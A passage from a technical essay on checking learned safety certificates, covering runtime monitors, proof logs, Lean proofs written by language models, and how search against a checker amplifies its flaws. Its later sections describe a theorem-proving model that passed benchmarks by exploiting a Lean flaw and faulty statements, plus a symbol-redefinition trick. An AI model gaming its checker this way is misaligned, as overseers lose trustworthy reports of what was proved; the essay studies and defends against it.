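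The spacecraft has a mass of 12 kilograms and the model uses one-second steps, so an error of 0.0172 metres per second corresponds to an unmodelled force of about 0.2 newtons. This is a useful margin, since the thrusters provide at most 1 newton. On the pendulum, according to the equations as printed, full motor torque changes the angular velocity by 8 radians per second in one step. An error of 0.0084 is about 0.1% of that, and a real motor could easily be less accurate.

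The controllers often still worked when errors exceeded the certified limits. In docking, with worst-case errors of 0.03, controllers trained with the two methods based on the Lipschitz constant reached the goal safely in every run, while those from standard training did so in 41% of runs. With random errors of up to 0.05, every method, including standard training, succeeded in every run. Random errors tend to cancel out, so a test with only random errors would have shown no difference between the methods.

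The guarantee assumes that the error in the next state stays within the same fixed limit wherever the system is. Wang and colleagues list faulty sensor readings and inaccurate controller outputs among the problems they leave for future work. An engineer could calculate how far such faults can move the next state and compare that with the certified limit, but the calculation would then be part of the trusted base.

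### When the guarantee is a probability

Some disturbances have no useful upper limit, or reach it so rarely that planning for it would rule out every practical controller. A certificate can then give a probability of safety instead. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use a standard set of conditions for discrete time, in which B has a different scale from the one used so far:

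1. B is never negative.
2. B is at least 1 at every state outside the safe set.
3. From any state in the safe set, the expected value of B at the next step is at most its current value.

The probability of ever leaving the safe set is then at most B(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state. This holds for the same reason that a gambler who starts with 16 pence, can't go into debt and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 16% chance of ever reaching one pound.

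In one example, the safe set is −1 < x < 1, and each step replaces x with (0.5 + 1.5ξ)x(1 − x²), where ξ is random noise spread evenly between −1 and 1. The certificate is B(x) = x². The average of (0.5 + 1.5ξ)² is 1, so the expected next value of B is x²(1 − x²)², which is never more than x². If the system starts at x = 0.4, the certificate guarantees that it stays safe with a probability of at least 84%.

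The true probability of staying in the safe set is 100%, because 0.5 + 1.5ξ is at most 2 in absolute value and x(1 − x²) is at most 0.385, so the next state is always within 0.77 of zero. The certificate is valid but pessimistic. Its validity also depends on the exact distribution of the noise. If ξ ranged from −1.2 to 1.2, the average of the squared factor would be 1.33, and B would rise on average near zero. That would make the certificate invalid, although the system still could not leave the safe set.

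*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) drops the assumption that engineers know the distribution of the noise. Its method first looks for a region within the safe set that no possible noise can push the system out of, which requires knowing the range of the noise but not how likely each value is. It then uses recorded noise samples to show that the system probably reaches this region before leaving the safe set. The paper proves that such a region exists if and only if at least one starting state has some chance of staying safe forever, so when there is no such region, there is no long-term safety to certify.

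The result might be, for example, 99% confidence that the system stays safe with a probability of at least 95%. The 95% is a probability over future noise. Because the recorded samples might by bad luck be unrepresentative, the result also has a confidence level, and 99% means that the procedure accepts a false certificate at most 1% of the time. Wu and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are known and continuous, that the samples are independent, and that the noise keeps the same distribution and stays within a known bounded set. The assumption about the noise is empirical, as is ε.

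When a proof has several stages, their failure probabilities can add up. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) questions an earlier method for using the same confidence parameter at several stages. If each of ten stages has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 10%. The paper's own method requires neither known dynamics nor a known noise distribution, but it certifies only the next step. If every step carried an independent risk of 0.1%, a run of 1,000 steps would have only about a 37% chance of staying safe throughout.

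When the dynamics are unknown, samples alone are not enough, because the system could behave differently between them. According to *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, some methods assume that the dynamics are linear or have another known structure. Others, as Wu and colleagues note, assume Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. Suppose a measurement shows B falling at a rate of 1, and this rate changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. B must then be falling everywhere within 0.1 of that state. But a finite set of samples can't establish the limit of 10, since the rate could spike between any two of them. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about how fast the unknown dynamics can change, instead of an assumption about the model.

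The number of samples also grows quickly with the dimension of the state space. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, compare covering a whole state space with covering one trajectory. By their rough count, the spacing in this example would require about a million samples for a six-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, but only about ten for a path of length 1.

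### Looking a few seconds ahead

This difference suggests checking the certificate while the system runs, and only where the system is about to go. At each observation, Henzinger and colleagues' monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a fixed time. The computation allows for any control input within known limits, so the controller can be unknown. Further checks are necessary only if the region touches the unsafe set. In that case, the monitor finds a place between the current state and the unsafe set where B = 0. It checks the certificate's conditions in the linear piece of the network there, and then in neighbouring pieces. If a check fails, a backup controller can take over.

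The monitor has to account for the system's movement during each check. Suppose the backup controller needs h seconds to act. The monitor's verdict arrives one observation interval late and has to remain valid until the next verdict, so the monitor looks ahead by h plus two observation intervals. Henzinger and colleagues prove that, if each check finishes within one interval, a favourable verdict guarantees the certificate's conditions along the trajectory for the next h seconds.

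The monitor was tested on a satellite approaching another in orbit, a system with a six-dimensional state. An ordinary verifier had already confirmed two small certificates and refuted a 16-layer one, but could neither confirm nor refute an 8-layer one in two hours. In 323 runs from random starting states, the monitor raised no warnings for the two confirmed certificates. With a 4-second lookahead, it flagged 5 runs for each of the other two. With a 20-second lookahead, it flagged 164 runs for the 8-layer certificate and 181 for the 16-layer one. The average time per step stayed below 16 milliseconds, within the control interval of 0.1 seconds.

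A flagged run may be safe. The region covers every permitted input, so the violation may lie where the actual controller would never take the system. Longer lookahead enlarges the region, which is partly why it finds more faults in the certificate.

The monitor can't correct for a wrong model, because it uses that model to predict the region. It starts each prediction from the latest observed state, though, which limits how far errors can build up. A constant error a in the satellite's acceleration displaces it by 2a after 2 seconds and by 200a after 20 seconds. Engineers could enlarge the region to allow for this, but they would need a trustworthy ε. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that checks near the boundary may involve many pieces of the network and take longer, and that no backup may be able to save a system that is about to leave the certified region.

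### Betting against the certificate

The monitor from Cao, Wu and colleagues uses no model. It tracks the value of B along the real trajectory and tests whether B rises on average, which would violate the third condition for random systems.

The monitor tests the certificate by betting imaginary money that B will rise. It starts with 1 unit. At each step it chooses a stake λ before observing the change Δ in B, then multiplies its money by 1 + λΔ. It raises an alarm if the money reaches 20 units. If the certificate is valid, the bets are never favourable, so the chance of an alarm at any point in the run is at most 5%. Engineers can therefore check the total after every step without increasing the risk of a false alarm. But the 5% limit applies to each run separately, so a machine that makes hundreds of runs needs a higher threshold to keep the overall risk low.

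The choice of stake affects how quickly the monitor detects a problem. Always betting the largest permitted stake, λ = 1/B, makes the money equal to the current value of B divided by its starting value. Suppose B falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and then climbs to 0.4. A monitor that always bets the maximum ends with 2 units, while one that bets the maximum only during the climb ends with 20 and raises an alarm. Cao, Wu and colleagues' strategy approximates the second by not betting while B has recently been falling.

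One experiment used an oscillator with two state variables and a certificate, B, produced by a numerical sum-of-squares program. B was valid for the original system, as far as a numerical result can establish that. After 100 steps, the experiment added a random input to the second variable. At the state (−0.07, 0.30), B is 0.1986, but its expected next value with the new input is 0.2032, which proves that the certificate is invalid for the changed system.

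With the 5% threshold, the monitor raised no alarms on the original oscillator. After the change, its alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82% of the starting states, compared with 18% for the strategy of always betting the maximum. These alarms correctly indicated that the certificate no longer held, although the oscillator never left its safe set in a million runs with the added input.

Cao, Wu and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm controlled by a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without intervention, and in 19 when an alarm could trigger an emergency stop. The alarm never went off in the 30 runs without a fault. The stop did not help the arm finish its task, which it completed in 10 of the faulty runs with the stop and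 12 without it.

To achieve this, they lowered the threshold early in each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the threshold fixed at the 10% level, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs. Some faults moved it out within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated to raise an alarm.

The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure detection. The system may approach an unsafe state without an alarm, as long as B changes in ways consistent with the certificate. The monitor also gets evidence only from the states that the system visits, and that evidence takes time to accumulate. In another of the paper's tests, a learned certificate was invalid from the start, but the monitor raised no alarms in the first 100 steps, because the evidence took about 300 steps to reach the threshold.

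## Can the solver's answer itself be checked?

An SMT solver usually gives an unsat answer without any evidence that can be checked. Some solvers can also write a proof log, which contains enough of the reasoning for a second, much simpler program to confirm the answer. If that program accepts the log, we no longer need to trust the solver, just as we don't need to trust the generator once its certificate has been checked.

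### Adding up to a contradiction

Suppose a solver reports that no x and y satisfy x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1 and x + y ≤ 1 together. Writing every inequality with ≤ gives

−x ≤ −1
−y ≤ −1
x + y ≤ 1.

The left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to −1. A solution would therefore make 0 ≤ −1 true, so there isn't one.

Other cases need scaling first. If the last inequality is 2x + y ≤ 1, doubling the first one makes the sum 0 ≤ −2. The log is the list of multipliers, here 2, 1 and 1. The multipliers can't be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. The solver may need a long search to find them, but the checker only has to multiply and add, which it can do exactly with fractions.

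The Farkas lemma states that a finite set of linear inequalities has no solution if and only if such multipliers exist. Every correct unsat answer about linear inequalities therefore has a log with one number per inequality. Safety depends only on the easy half of the lemma, that the inequalities have no solution if multipliers produce a contradiction. If the other half were false, some correct unsat answers would have no log, but a wrong one still could not have a valid log.

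### Proof trees for neural networks

A ReLU network becomes linear once we know which neurons are on. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) used this fact to add proof logs to the verifier Marabou. They knew of no earlier network verifier that could prove its unsat answers.

The two-neuron network from earlier, B(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), shows how such a proof works. B has to be positive for every x from −1 to 1. If h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the two neurons, a violation would need h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1.5. The proof considers two cases:

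- The first neuron is on, so x ≥ 0 and h₁ = x. The second neuron's input, −x, is at most 0, so h₂ is at most 0. The sum h₁ + h₂ is then at most x, which is at most 1.
- The first neuron is off, so x ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0. The second neuron's input is at most 1, so h₂ is at most 1, and so is the sum.

In both cases a violation would require 1.5 ≤ 1. The log is a tree with one branching and two leaves, and each leaf holds the multipliers that lead to its contradiction. Both cases also use the rule that if a ReLU's input is at most some nonnegative number, its output is at most that number too.

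The checker must confirm that the tree starts from the right query, that each split covers both the on and off cases of a neuron in that query, and that each ReLU step follows a rule on a fixed list. It then checks the arithmetic at every leaf. If the verifier had omitted the case where the first neuron is off, the checker would find only one branch and reject the log.

Marabou may tighten the limits on its variables thousands of times during a run, so a log of every step would be very long. Isac and colleagues instead keep two lists of multipliers for each variable, one to justify its current upper limit and one to justify its current lower limit. The space these lists take depends on the number of variables and equations, not on the number of steps. The tree can still have exponentially many leaves, however. A method that found a short proof for every unsat answer would settle a major open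 problem in complexity theory, so there may be no way to keep all logs short.

The test case was ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. With four properties per network there were 180 queries, and Marabou returned unsat on 113 of them. The proofs had over 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per query. Producing them added 5.7% to the running time on average. Checking them usually took less time than solving the queries had. (The reported average is that checking was shorter "by a factor of 66.5%", which could mean that it took either one third or two thirds as long.)

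The checker rejected 77 leaves, about one in 19,000. They affected 16 of the 113 queries, because a proof fails if any of its leaves does. Isac and colleagues passed each rejected leaf to the SMT solver cvc5, which returned unsat on all 77 in under 20 seconds each. Marabou's conclusions had been right, but rounding errors had probably made some of its multipliers wrong. This repair is practical because a single leaf is a much simpler problem than the whole query. However, it adds cvc5 to the trusted base unless cvc5 supplies its own log for that leaf.

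The proofs also do not cover everything Marabou does. It simplifies each query before it starts recording the proof, so a bug at that stage could produce a valid proof about the wrong network. Isac and colleagues also switched off some of Marabou's methods for tightening limits in their experiment because those methods could not yet produce proofs, so the true overhead of proof logging may be higher than 5.7%.

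The method works for ReLUs and other functions made up of linear pieces, but not for smooth ones such as tanh. For a ReLU barrier certificate, it can prove the conditions on the initial and unsafe sets. It can prove the third condition only if the system's dynamics also consist of linear pieces.

### Checking the checker

Isac and colleagues wrote their checker in C++ with floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could cause errors there too. At each leaf, the checker accepts the contradiction if the largest possible value of a certain sum is negative. Suppose that value is 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ − 0.5, which equals 0.5. In double precision, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶ and the result is −0.5, so the checker would accept a contradiction that doesn't exist. Such numbers are unlikely in an ordinary network, but an untrusted supplier could choose weights that produce them.

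In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. Imandra can calculate without rounding, and it lets programmers prove theorems about the same code they run, so they don't need a separate mathematical model that might differ from the program.

A year later, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) reported proofs of three main facts:

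- If the multipliers at a leaf produce a contradiction, the linear part of the query has no solution.
- The on and off cases of a ReLU together cover every possible solution.
- Each of the eight ReLU rules that Marabou uses is valid.

The theorem a user would most want is that the original query has no solution whenever the program accepts a whole tree. The paper leaves this theorem for future work. Until someone proves it, a bug in the code that connects the verified parts could still let a bad proof through. "Certified" in the paper's title therefore applies to the core of the checker but not yet to the whole program.

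Exact arithmetic and verifiable code made checking much slower. On ACAS Xu proofs, the 2023 version took about 150 times as long as the C++ checker, though always less than 40 minutes. The 2024 version was tested on 90 proofs about a network that steers a small robot. Both checkers accepted all 90, but the C++ checker averaged about 0.05 seconds per proof and the Imandra one about 106 seconds. Marabou took about 0.92 seconds to solve each query and write its proof, so checking a proof with Imandra took over 100 times as long as producing it.

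This weakens the usual argument that checking is faster than finding, at least for now. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the slowdown to data structures they chose for being easy to reason about, and they expect faster ones to help. The delay also matters less because a synthesis loop can use the fast checker, or none, while it searches for a certificate, and only has to run the exact checker once, on the final proof.

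The check then relies on Imandra's prover, the checker's compiler, and the library that handles exact numbers. Many other projects use these tools, so people are more likely to find errors in them than in a checker written for a single verifier.

### Logs for nonlinear obligations

Most barrier obligations contain products of variables, so the Farkas lemma does not apply to them directly, but the same idea often still works. In an earlier example, the solver's method tested seven numbers to show that no x satisfies both x² − 1 = 0 and −2x² ≥ 0. Adding twice the equation to the inequality gives a shorter proof, because the result is −2 ≥ 0, which is false.

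Sums of squares extend this to harder obligations. In the four-dimensional system that we checked by hand, with y₁ = x₁ − 4.5 and y₂ = x₂ − 1.5 as before, the Lie derivative of B equals

−(15 + 0.6·B + 0.4y₁² + 0.4y₂² + (y₁ − y₂)² + 0.4x₃²).

Where B = 0, the bracket is 15 plus a sum of squares, so the Lie derivative is at most −15. This line is a complete proof log for the third obligation. The checker only has to multiply out the expression and compare its coefficients with those of ∇B·f, without searching the boundary.

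Optimisers find such formulas in floating point, so someone has to make them exact before they can serve as a log. For p(x) = 2x² − 2x + 1, the optimiser in the earlier example returned a matrix with rows (1.000001, −1) and (−1, 1.999999). Rounding the entries to whole numbers produces rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), which match p exactly and give p(x) = (1 − x)² + x². With larger matrices, rounding each entry separately can produce a matrix that no longer matches the polynomial. Peyrl and Parrilo's method rounds the entries to fractions and then adjusts them until every coefficient agrees again. A final check in exact arithmetic confirms that the matrix still has no negative eigenvalues.

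An eigenvalue of exactly zero may leave no room for such an adjustment, as with the earlier test for rounding errors. Devadze and co-workers have checked exact sum-of-squares proofs of stability in the proof assistant Minlog, according to Cao and colleagues.

Not every true polynomial obligation has a convenient sum of squares, and SMT solvers often use cylindrical algebraic decomposition instead. A log of that method is harder to check than a sum of squares because the checker would have to confirm that the cells cover the whole space and that no polynomial changes sign within a cell, which repeats much of the solver's work. The solver cvc5 can write proof logs, but how much a log reduces the trusted base depends on how finely it breaks down such steps. If a log records a large algebraic step as a single line, the checker has to either redo the step or accept it without checking.

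A solver like dReal splits the domain into boxes, so a log of an unsat answer could list them. The checker would confirm that the boxes cover the domain, then recompute the formula's range on each box and check that it excludes a violation. One box is enough to show that x² + 0.0005 ≤ 0 has no solution between −1 and 1. The same query shifted by 1, x² − 2x + 1.0005 ≤ 0 on the interval from 0 to 2, needs roughly 280 boxes if the checker bounds each term separately. Such logs can become very large in several dimensions. If the formula contains a sine, the checker also needs a proven way to bound it.

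A δ-sat answer can't be upgraded in this way, because its evidence concerns only the weakened query.

Rechecking logs also avoids the harder task of proving a whole solver correct. As of 2024, Desmartin and colleagues knew of no SMT solver verified in a proof assistant. The closest work they found connected proof assistants to SMT solvers and rechecked the evidence the solvers returned.

### Proofs in Lean for what the solvers leave open

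The alternative to a log is to prove the obligation separately in a proof assistant. Cao and colleagues' system, LLM2Cert, does this for the obligations that its solvers cannot settle, and for some others. A program generates the obligations from a fixed specification, tests them quickly on sampled states, and sends the polynomial ones to SMT solvers. For the rest, a language model chooses between the solvers and Lean. A poor choice by the language model can waste time, but it can't cause a false obligation to be proven.

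A language model writes the Lean proofs too, and the main danger is that it might prove something easier than the obligation. The program therefore writes the theorem statement and all the definitions, and the model supplies only the proof. The program rejects any proof that contains "sorry", a placeholder that Lean provisionally accepts in place of a missing argument. It also rejects new axioms, because a false axiom can be used to prove anything. Once a proof compiles, the program lists every axiom the proof depends on and accepts the proof only if all of them are among Lean's three standard axioms. If the model claims an obligation is false, it must give a counterexample in exact fractions, which the program checks by substitution.

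Holding the statement constant makes it safe to give the model feedback from Lean. A model translating English into Lean can respond to an error message by changing what the statement means, but here it can change only the proof. Feedback also made repairs much more successful in an experiment by Cao and colleagues on 26 obligations whose first proof had failed. The model repaired one when told only that its proof had failed, 17 when given Lean's raw error messages, and 21 when the messages were sorted by type and accompanied by relevant theorems from Lean's library.

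The earlier example with a cosine and an unbounded domain shows what such a proof adds. The system is

x₁′ = x₂ + u₀
x₂′ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁,

and the model proposed the controls u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²). In the sign convention used here, its certificate is B = x₁² + x₂² − 1. B must fall everywhere on the unit circle, and its rate of fall is the sum of three parts:

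- 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²). Neither x₁² nor x₂² exceeds 1 on the circle, so this is at least x₁² + x₂² = 1.
- (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂. The product x₁x₂ is at most 0.5 in size, so this is at least −0.7.
- 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂². This is never negative, because a cosine is never below −1.

B therefore falls at a rate of at least 0.3. The proof needs only one simple fact about the cosine. Before it succeeded, the model referred to a theorem by a name Lean didn't recognise, then used the right theorem with the wrong syntax.

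The two kinds of checker complement each other. Cao and colleagues ran the whole search with SMT solvers only, with Lean only and with both, allowing 40 minutes per system:

| Checkers available | Systems from the literature (80) | Extended systems (11) | New systems (14) | All (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Both | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

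The extended systems are harder versions of published ones, with, for example, more dimensions or tighter limits on the controls. The new systems have five to ten dimensions and contain non-polynomial terms. The combination helps most here, probably because each certificate has several obligations and a system remains unsolved if even one of them is unsettled.

Of the 24 systems that the full version did not solve, six never produced a readable candidate before time ran out. The other 18 reached Lean, and most of those runs timed out. Only three of the 24 runs included a confirmed violation of an obligation, so most of these failures do not show whether the certificates were valid.

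### How much still rests on the solvers?

Cao and colleagues also gave Lean the 81 verified certificates they had rechecked with SMT solvers alone. Each method had up to 15 minutes per obligation when used alone.

| Method | Certificates verified | Obligations sent to Lean | Mean time per verified certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers only | 59 of 81 | 0 of 296 | 3.7 seconds |
| Lean only | 64 of 81 | 296 of 296 | 579 seconds |
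| Both, as in the original run | 81 of 81 | 43 of 296 | 119 seconds |
| SMT solvers first, then Lean | 80 of 81 | 26 of 296 | 94 seconds |

The perfect score in the third row is automatic, because the 81 certificates are the ones this method had already verified. Cao and colleagues compiled the last row from separate records instead of running an experiment. The mean times also cover different sets of certificates, but that can't explain a factor of more than 150 between the solvers and Lean. The time for Lean includes the language model's search for each proof, which anyone rechecking a finished proof can skip.

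In the original run, 253 of the 296 obligations were accepted because an SMT solver returned unsat, and only 43 went to Lean. All 41 certificates for polynomial systems and 11 of the 40 others had no obligations proved in Lean. Even the cosine example depends on Z3 for two of its obligations and on cvc5 for a third. The system accepts these answers without a proof log. Lean has verified the general theorem that the obligations imply safety, but not most of the obligations for particular systems. Z3, cvc5, Yices and dReal therefore remain in the trusted base, along with the code that translates obligations into their input languages.

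The results suggest that much of this dependence on the solvers is avoidable. Lean alone proved every obligation for 64 of the 81 certificates, so those could be checked without the solvers in about ten extra minutes each. That delay is minor for a flight controller but substantial in a search that tests thousands of candidates. For the other 17 certificates, the model did not find all the proofs in time.

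Lean verified 21 certificates that the solvers could not, and 43 certificates passed under both. For a false obligation to pass both checks, a solver bug would have to coincide with an error in Lean or its kernel. Passing both checks is stronger evidence than agreement between two SMT solvers, because a solver searches for a counterexample while Lean's kernel checks the steps of an argument.

Lean also received some obligations that the solvers could have handled. If the solvers had tried every obligation first, they would have settled 270 within 30 seconds, 17 more than in the original run. Cao and colleagues present this solvers-first order as an option that uses fewer resources. But the original run was slightly better for trust, because a small kernel has checked proofs of those 17 obligations.

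### The statement that remains

A proof log or a Lean proof removes doubt about whether a statement follows from its premises, but someone still has to check that the statement is the one that needed to be proved.

Neural networks are difficult partly because the standard exchange format has no formal semantics, so someone must define exactly what the network computes. *TorchLean* (George et al., 2026) addresses this by formalising neural networks in Lean. Cao and colleagues place it among recent work that defines what networks compute inside the proof assistant and checks bounds for learned controllers there. A bound proved this way is a theorem about a definition that people can read, and one kernel can check both the network's part of the argument and the control theory. Engineers still have to show that the deployed network matches the definition, including how it rounds.

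A log can help expose some bad statements because it shows which inequalities the proof used. The earlier typing mistake required both x ≥ 2 and x ≤ −2. The log will show −x ≤ −2 added to x ≤ −2 to get 0 ≤ −4, with a multiplier of zero for every other inequality. The proof doesn't use B, which is a clear sign that the query was impossible from the start.

Other mistakes leave no such trace. In the earlier example where x − x³/6 replaced sin x, the certificate was B(x) = x − 2.75. The encoded Lie derivative where B = 0 is exactly −275/384, and any proof assistant would confirm that this is negative. The proof uses both B and the dynamics, as it should, and nothing in it reveals that the real system still reaches the unsafe set.

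## What changes when the generator is optimised against the checker?

The generator determines which candidates the checker receives, and how many, even though it is not part of the trusted base. A checker bug that affects one bad candidate in 10,000 hardly matters to an engineer who submits a single handmade certificate, but a long search may well trigger it.

### How search multiplies rare errors

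Suppose a bad candidate passes with probability 1 in 10,000. If a generator submits 10,000 independent bad candidates, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

When the system is unsafe, no valid certificate exists, so the loop of generating and checking candidates continues until time runs out or the checker wrongly accepts one.

If the system is safe, the checker can accept valid candidates as well as bad ones. The next table shows the results of running 100,000 candidates through a checker that accepts 0.1% of the bad ones.

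| Valid candidates | Valid ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | False share of accepted certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 60 | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 500 (timeouts on the rest) | 99 | 17% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

If the loop stops at the first certificate the checker accepts, the last column is also the probability that this certificate is false. The third row shows that in a search, timeouts on valid candidates raise the share of accepted certificates that are false. Our earlier claim that rejecting a good candidate only makes a checker less useful therefore holds only for a single candidate. The share of false certificates is higher for difficult systems, because fewer candidates are valid and solvers time out more often.

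These pass rates are only illustrative, and a certificate search is often short. Taheri and colleagues' loop makes at most 25 proposals per system, so with a pass rate of 1 in 10,000, the risk of accepting a bad certificate is about 0.25% even if every proposal is bad. Language models that write mathematical proofs make many more attempts. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports results with up to 8,192 attempts per problem. At the same pass rate, that many attempts to prove an unprovable statement would give a 56% chance of accepting a false proof.

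The calculation assumes that candidates are independent. A checker normally returns the same result each time it receives the same candidate, so "1 in 10,000" is the share of the generator's bad candidates that trigger a flaw in the checker. If the 10,000 submissions were 100 different candidates repeated 100 times each, the risk would be about 1% instead of 63%. But feedback from the checker can raise the risk far above the figure for independent candidates.

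Suppose a bug makes the checker skip 1% of the unsafe set, and a candidate violates the condition in 50 tiny places scattered at random over that set. Without feedback, the candidate passes only if all 50 places lie in the skipped part, which has a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. With feedback, the checker reports a violation, the generator repairs it, and the loop repeats until the checker finds nothing more. If each repair affects only its own place, the loop ends with a false certificate whenever at least one of the 50 places lies in the skipped part, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Real repairs usually change the function elsewhere too, so they may fix a hidden violation, but only by accident, because the generator responds only to violations that the checker can find.

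Training on the checker's verdict changes what the generator proposes in future. In each training step of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the model writes 32 proofs for each of 256 problems. An accepted proof gets a reward of 1 and any other proof gets 0. Training then makes the model more likely to write proofs like those that scored above the average for their problem. A bad proof that passes gets the same reward as a valid one, and if the other 31 attempts at a problem fail, it is the only proof that training reinforces. Training can therefore make the use of a flaw more common even if the model has no intention to deceive. If each round doubled the share of attempts that use the flaw, ten rounds would raise it from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10.

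### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 case

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released this prover in April 2025 in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both write proofs in Lean. One test was PutnamBench, a set of 658 problems from a university mathematics competition. The large model solved 49 of them, and the small one solved 13 that the large one had not. Ren, Shao and colleagues described this surprising result as "skill discovery", noting that the small model often used functions about the sizes of sets that the large one never used. On other benchmarks, both models did better when they wrote out their reasoning first, but on PutnamBench the small model solved 23 problems without written reasoning and only 11 with it.

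Within a day, a reader pointed out in *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), a thread on the Lean Zulip forum for Lean users, that two proofs printed in the paper seemed to prove nothing of substance. Both contained a command that people use while still writing a proof, to search Lean's library for a useful theorem. If the search doesn't finish the step, the command leaves a gap, as the placeholder "sorry" does, and Lean normally issues a warning.

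DeepSeek used Lean 4.9.0, an older version with a flaw in its front end, the part that processes a proof before the kernel checks it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) confirms that several of the small model's PutnamBench proofs trigger the flaw. When the flaw occurs together with a certain other error, Lean drops the theorem without a warning before it reaches the kernel, so the kernel is not at fault. A former member of the DeepSeek team said that the previous prover's checking program relied on warning messages, and that the new one probably did too. If so, the program accepted these proofs because no warning appeared.

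The model may have learned this trick in training, or it may have produced it by coincidence. One forum user first argued for coincidence but changed his mind after finding that the unusual set-size functions supply the second error. *LeanTree* (2025) also treats the case as reinforcement learning exploiting an unchecked weakness. The trick could have "solved" almost any problem, yet the model used it on only a few, which suggests coincidence, though training may have stopped before the habit spread. Without the training records the evidence is circumstantial, but a step that serves no mathematical purpose and disables the checker is hard to explain as ordinary mathematics.

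The effect on the main results was small. When PutnamBench's maintainer rechecked the large model's 49 proofs with a stricter tool, all of them passed. Two of the problems had faulty statements that made them much too easy, so the corrected total is 47. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a paper on a later prover, also cites 47. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, who relayed suspicions that the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense". The suspicions were correct for some of the small model's proofs.

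According to Lean Zulip users, the DeepSeek team later revised its paper to acknowledge that the small model had used the flaw to pass several PutnamBench problems. In the revision, the team says the large model's outputs don't show this behaviour. The users also noticed that one proof had disappeared from the published solutions to MiniF2F, a benchmark of school-level competition problems. It was the only one of the original 439 that relied on the flaw. The original paper credited it to the large model, but the team had collected results for that part of the benchmark during a training process that also used a smaller model, so it isn't clear which model wrote it.

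### Faulty statements and other flaws

A prover can also get credit because of a mistake in the formal statement. In another Lean Zulip (2025) thread, a user describes a MiniF2F problem that was mistranslated into Lean. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 "proved" it by deriving a contradiction, from which anything follows. The revised DeepSeek paper reportedly gives a similar example from a combinatorics benchmark, in which the problem's assumptions contradicted each other. Both proofs are logically valid, so even a perfect kernel would accept them. These cases are analogous to a query that no state can satisfy.

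The two faulty statements among the 49 PutnamBench successes probably overstate how common such faults are in the whole benchmark. A mistake that makes a problem easier also makes it more likely to be solved. If a mistake makes the statement false, the problem is less likely to be among the successes, because it has no valid proof. When a prover's success rate is low, its successes are therefore a poor sample of the benchmark's statements, though they are a good place to look for mistakes.

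At least one other prover had found a weakness of this kind before DeepSeek's did. Jason Rute, who works on machine learning for theorem proving, recalled in the first thread that his group's prover had found an axiom the group had not thought to exclude, and that the axiom amounted to a contradiction.

Newer versions of Lean have had flaws too. In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that Lean 4.33.1 marked a bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The flaw affected every stable version up to that one, and the developers have fixed it in a preliminary release of 4.34.0. Security researchers reported this flaw, but training would have rewarded a prover for any proof that exploited it.

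### Four checks and what they miss

In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a summary for the DeepSeek team, Rute (2025) recommends running several checks together. The first compiles the proof again. The second lists every axiom the proof depends on and allows only Lean's three standard ones. The third exports the finished proof and rechecks it with the kernel, outside the session that produced it. The fourth compares the result with a reference copy of the theorem that the prover could not edit.

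Three kinds of bad submission illustrate how well these would have worked. The first is the vanishing theorem from the DeepSeek case. The second comes from a forum user who redefined the square-root symbol to mean "leave the number unchanged", after which Lean accepted 2 = √2. The third is a theorem with contradictory assumptions.

| Check | Vanishing theorem | Redefined symbol | Contradictory assumptions |
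|---|---|---|---|
| Compile again | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| List the axioms | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Run the kernel again | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Compare with a fixed statement | Caught | Caught | Missed |

The axiom check catches the vanishing theorem only by accident, because Lean reports that no theorem of that name exists. Rerunning the kernel misses it because there is nothing to export. With the redefined symbol, the kernel correctly confirms that 2 = 2, which isn't what the user seemed to be proving. Lean Zulip users tried this example on SafeVerify, which compares the compiled theorem with the required one, and SafeVerify rejected the proof.

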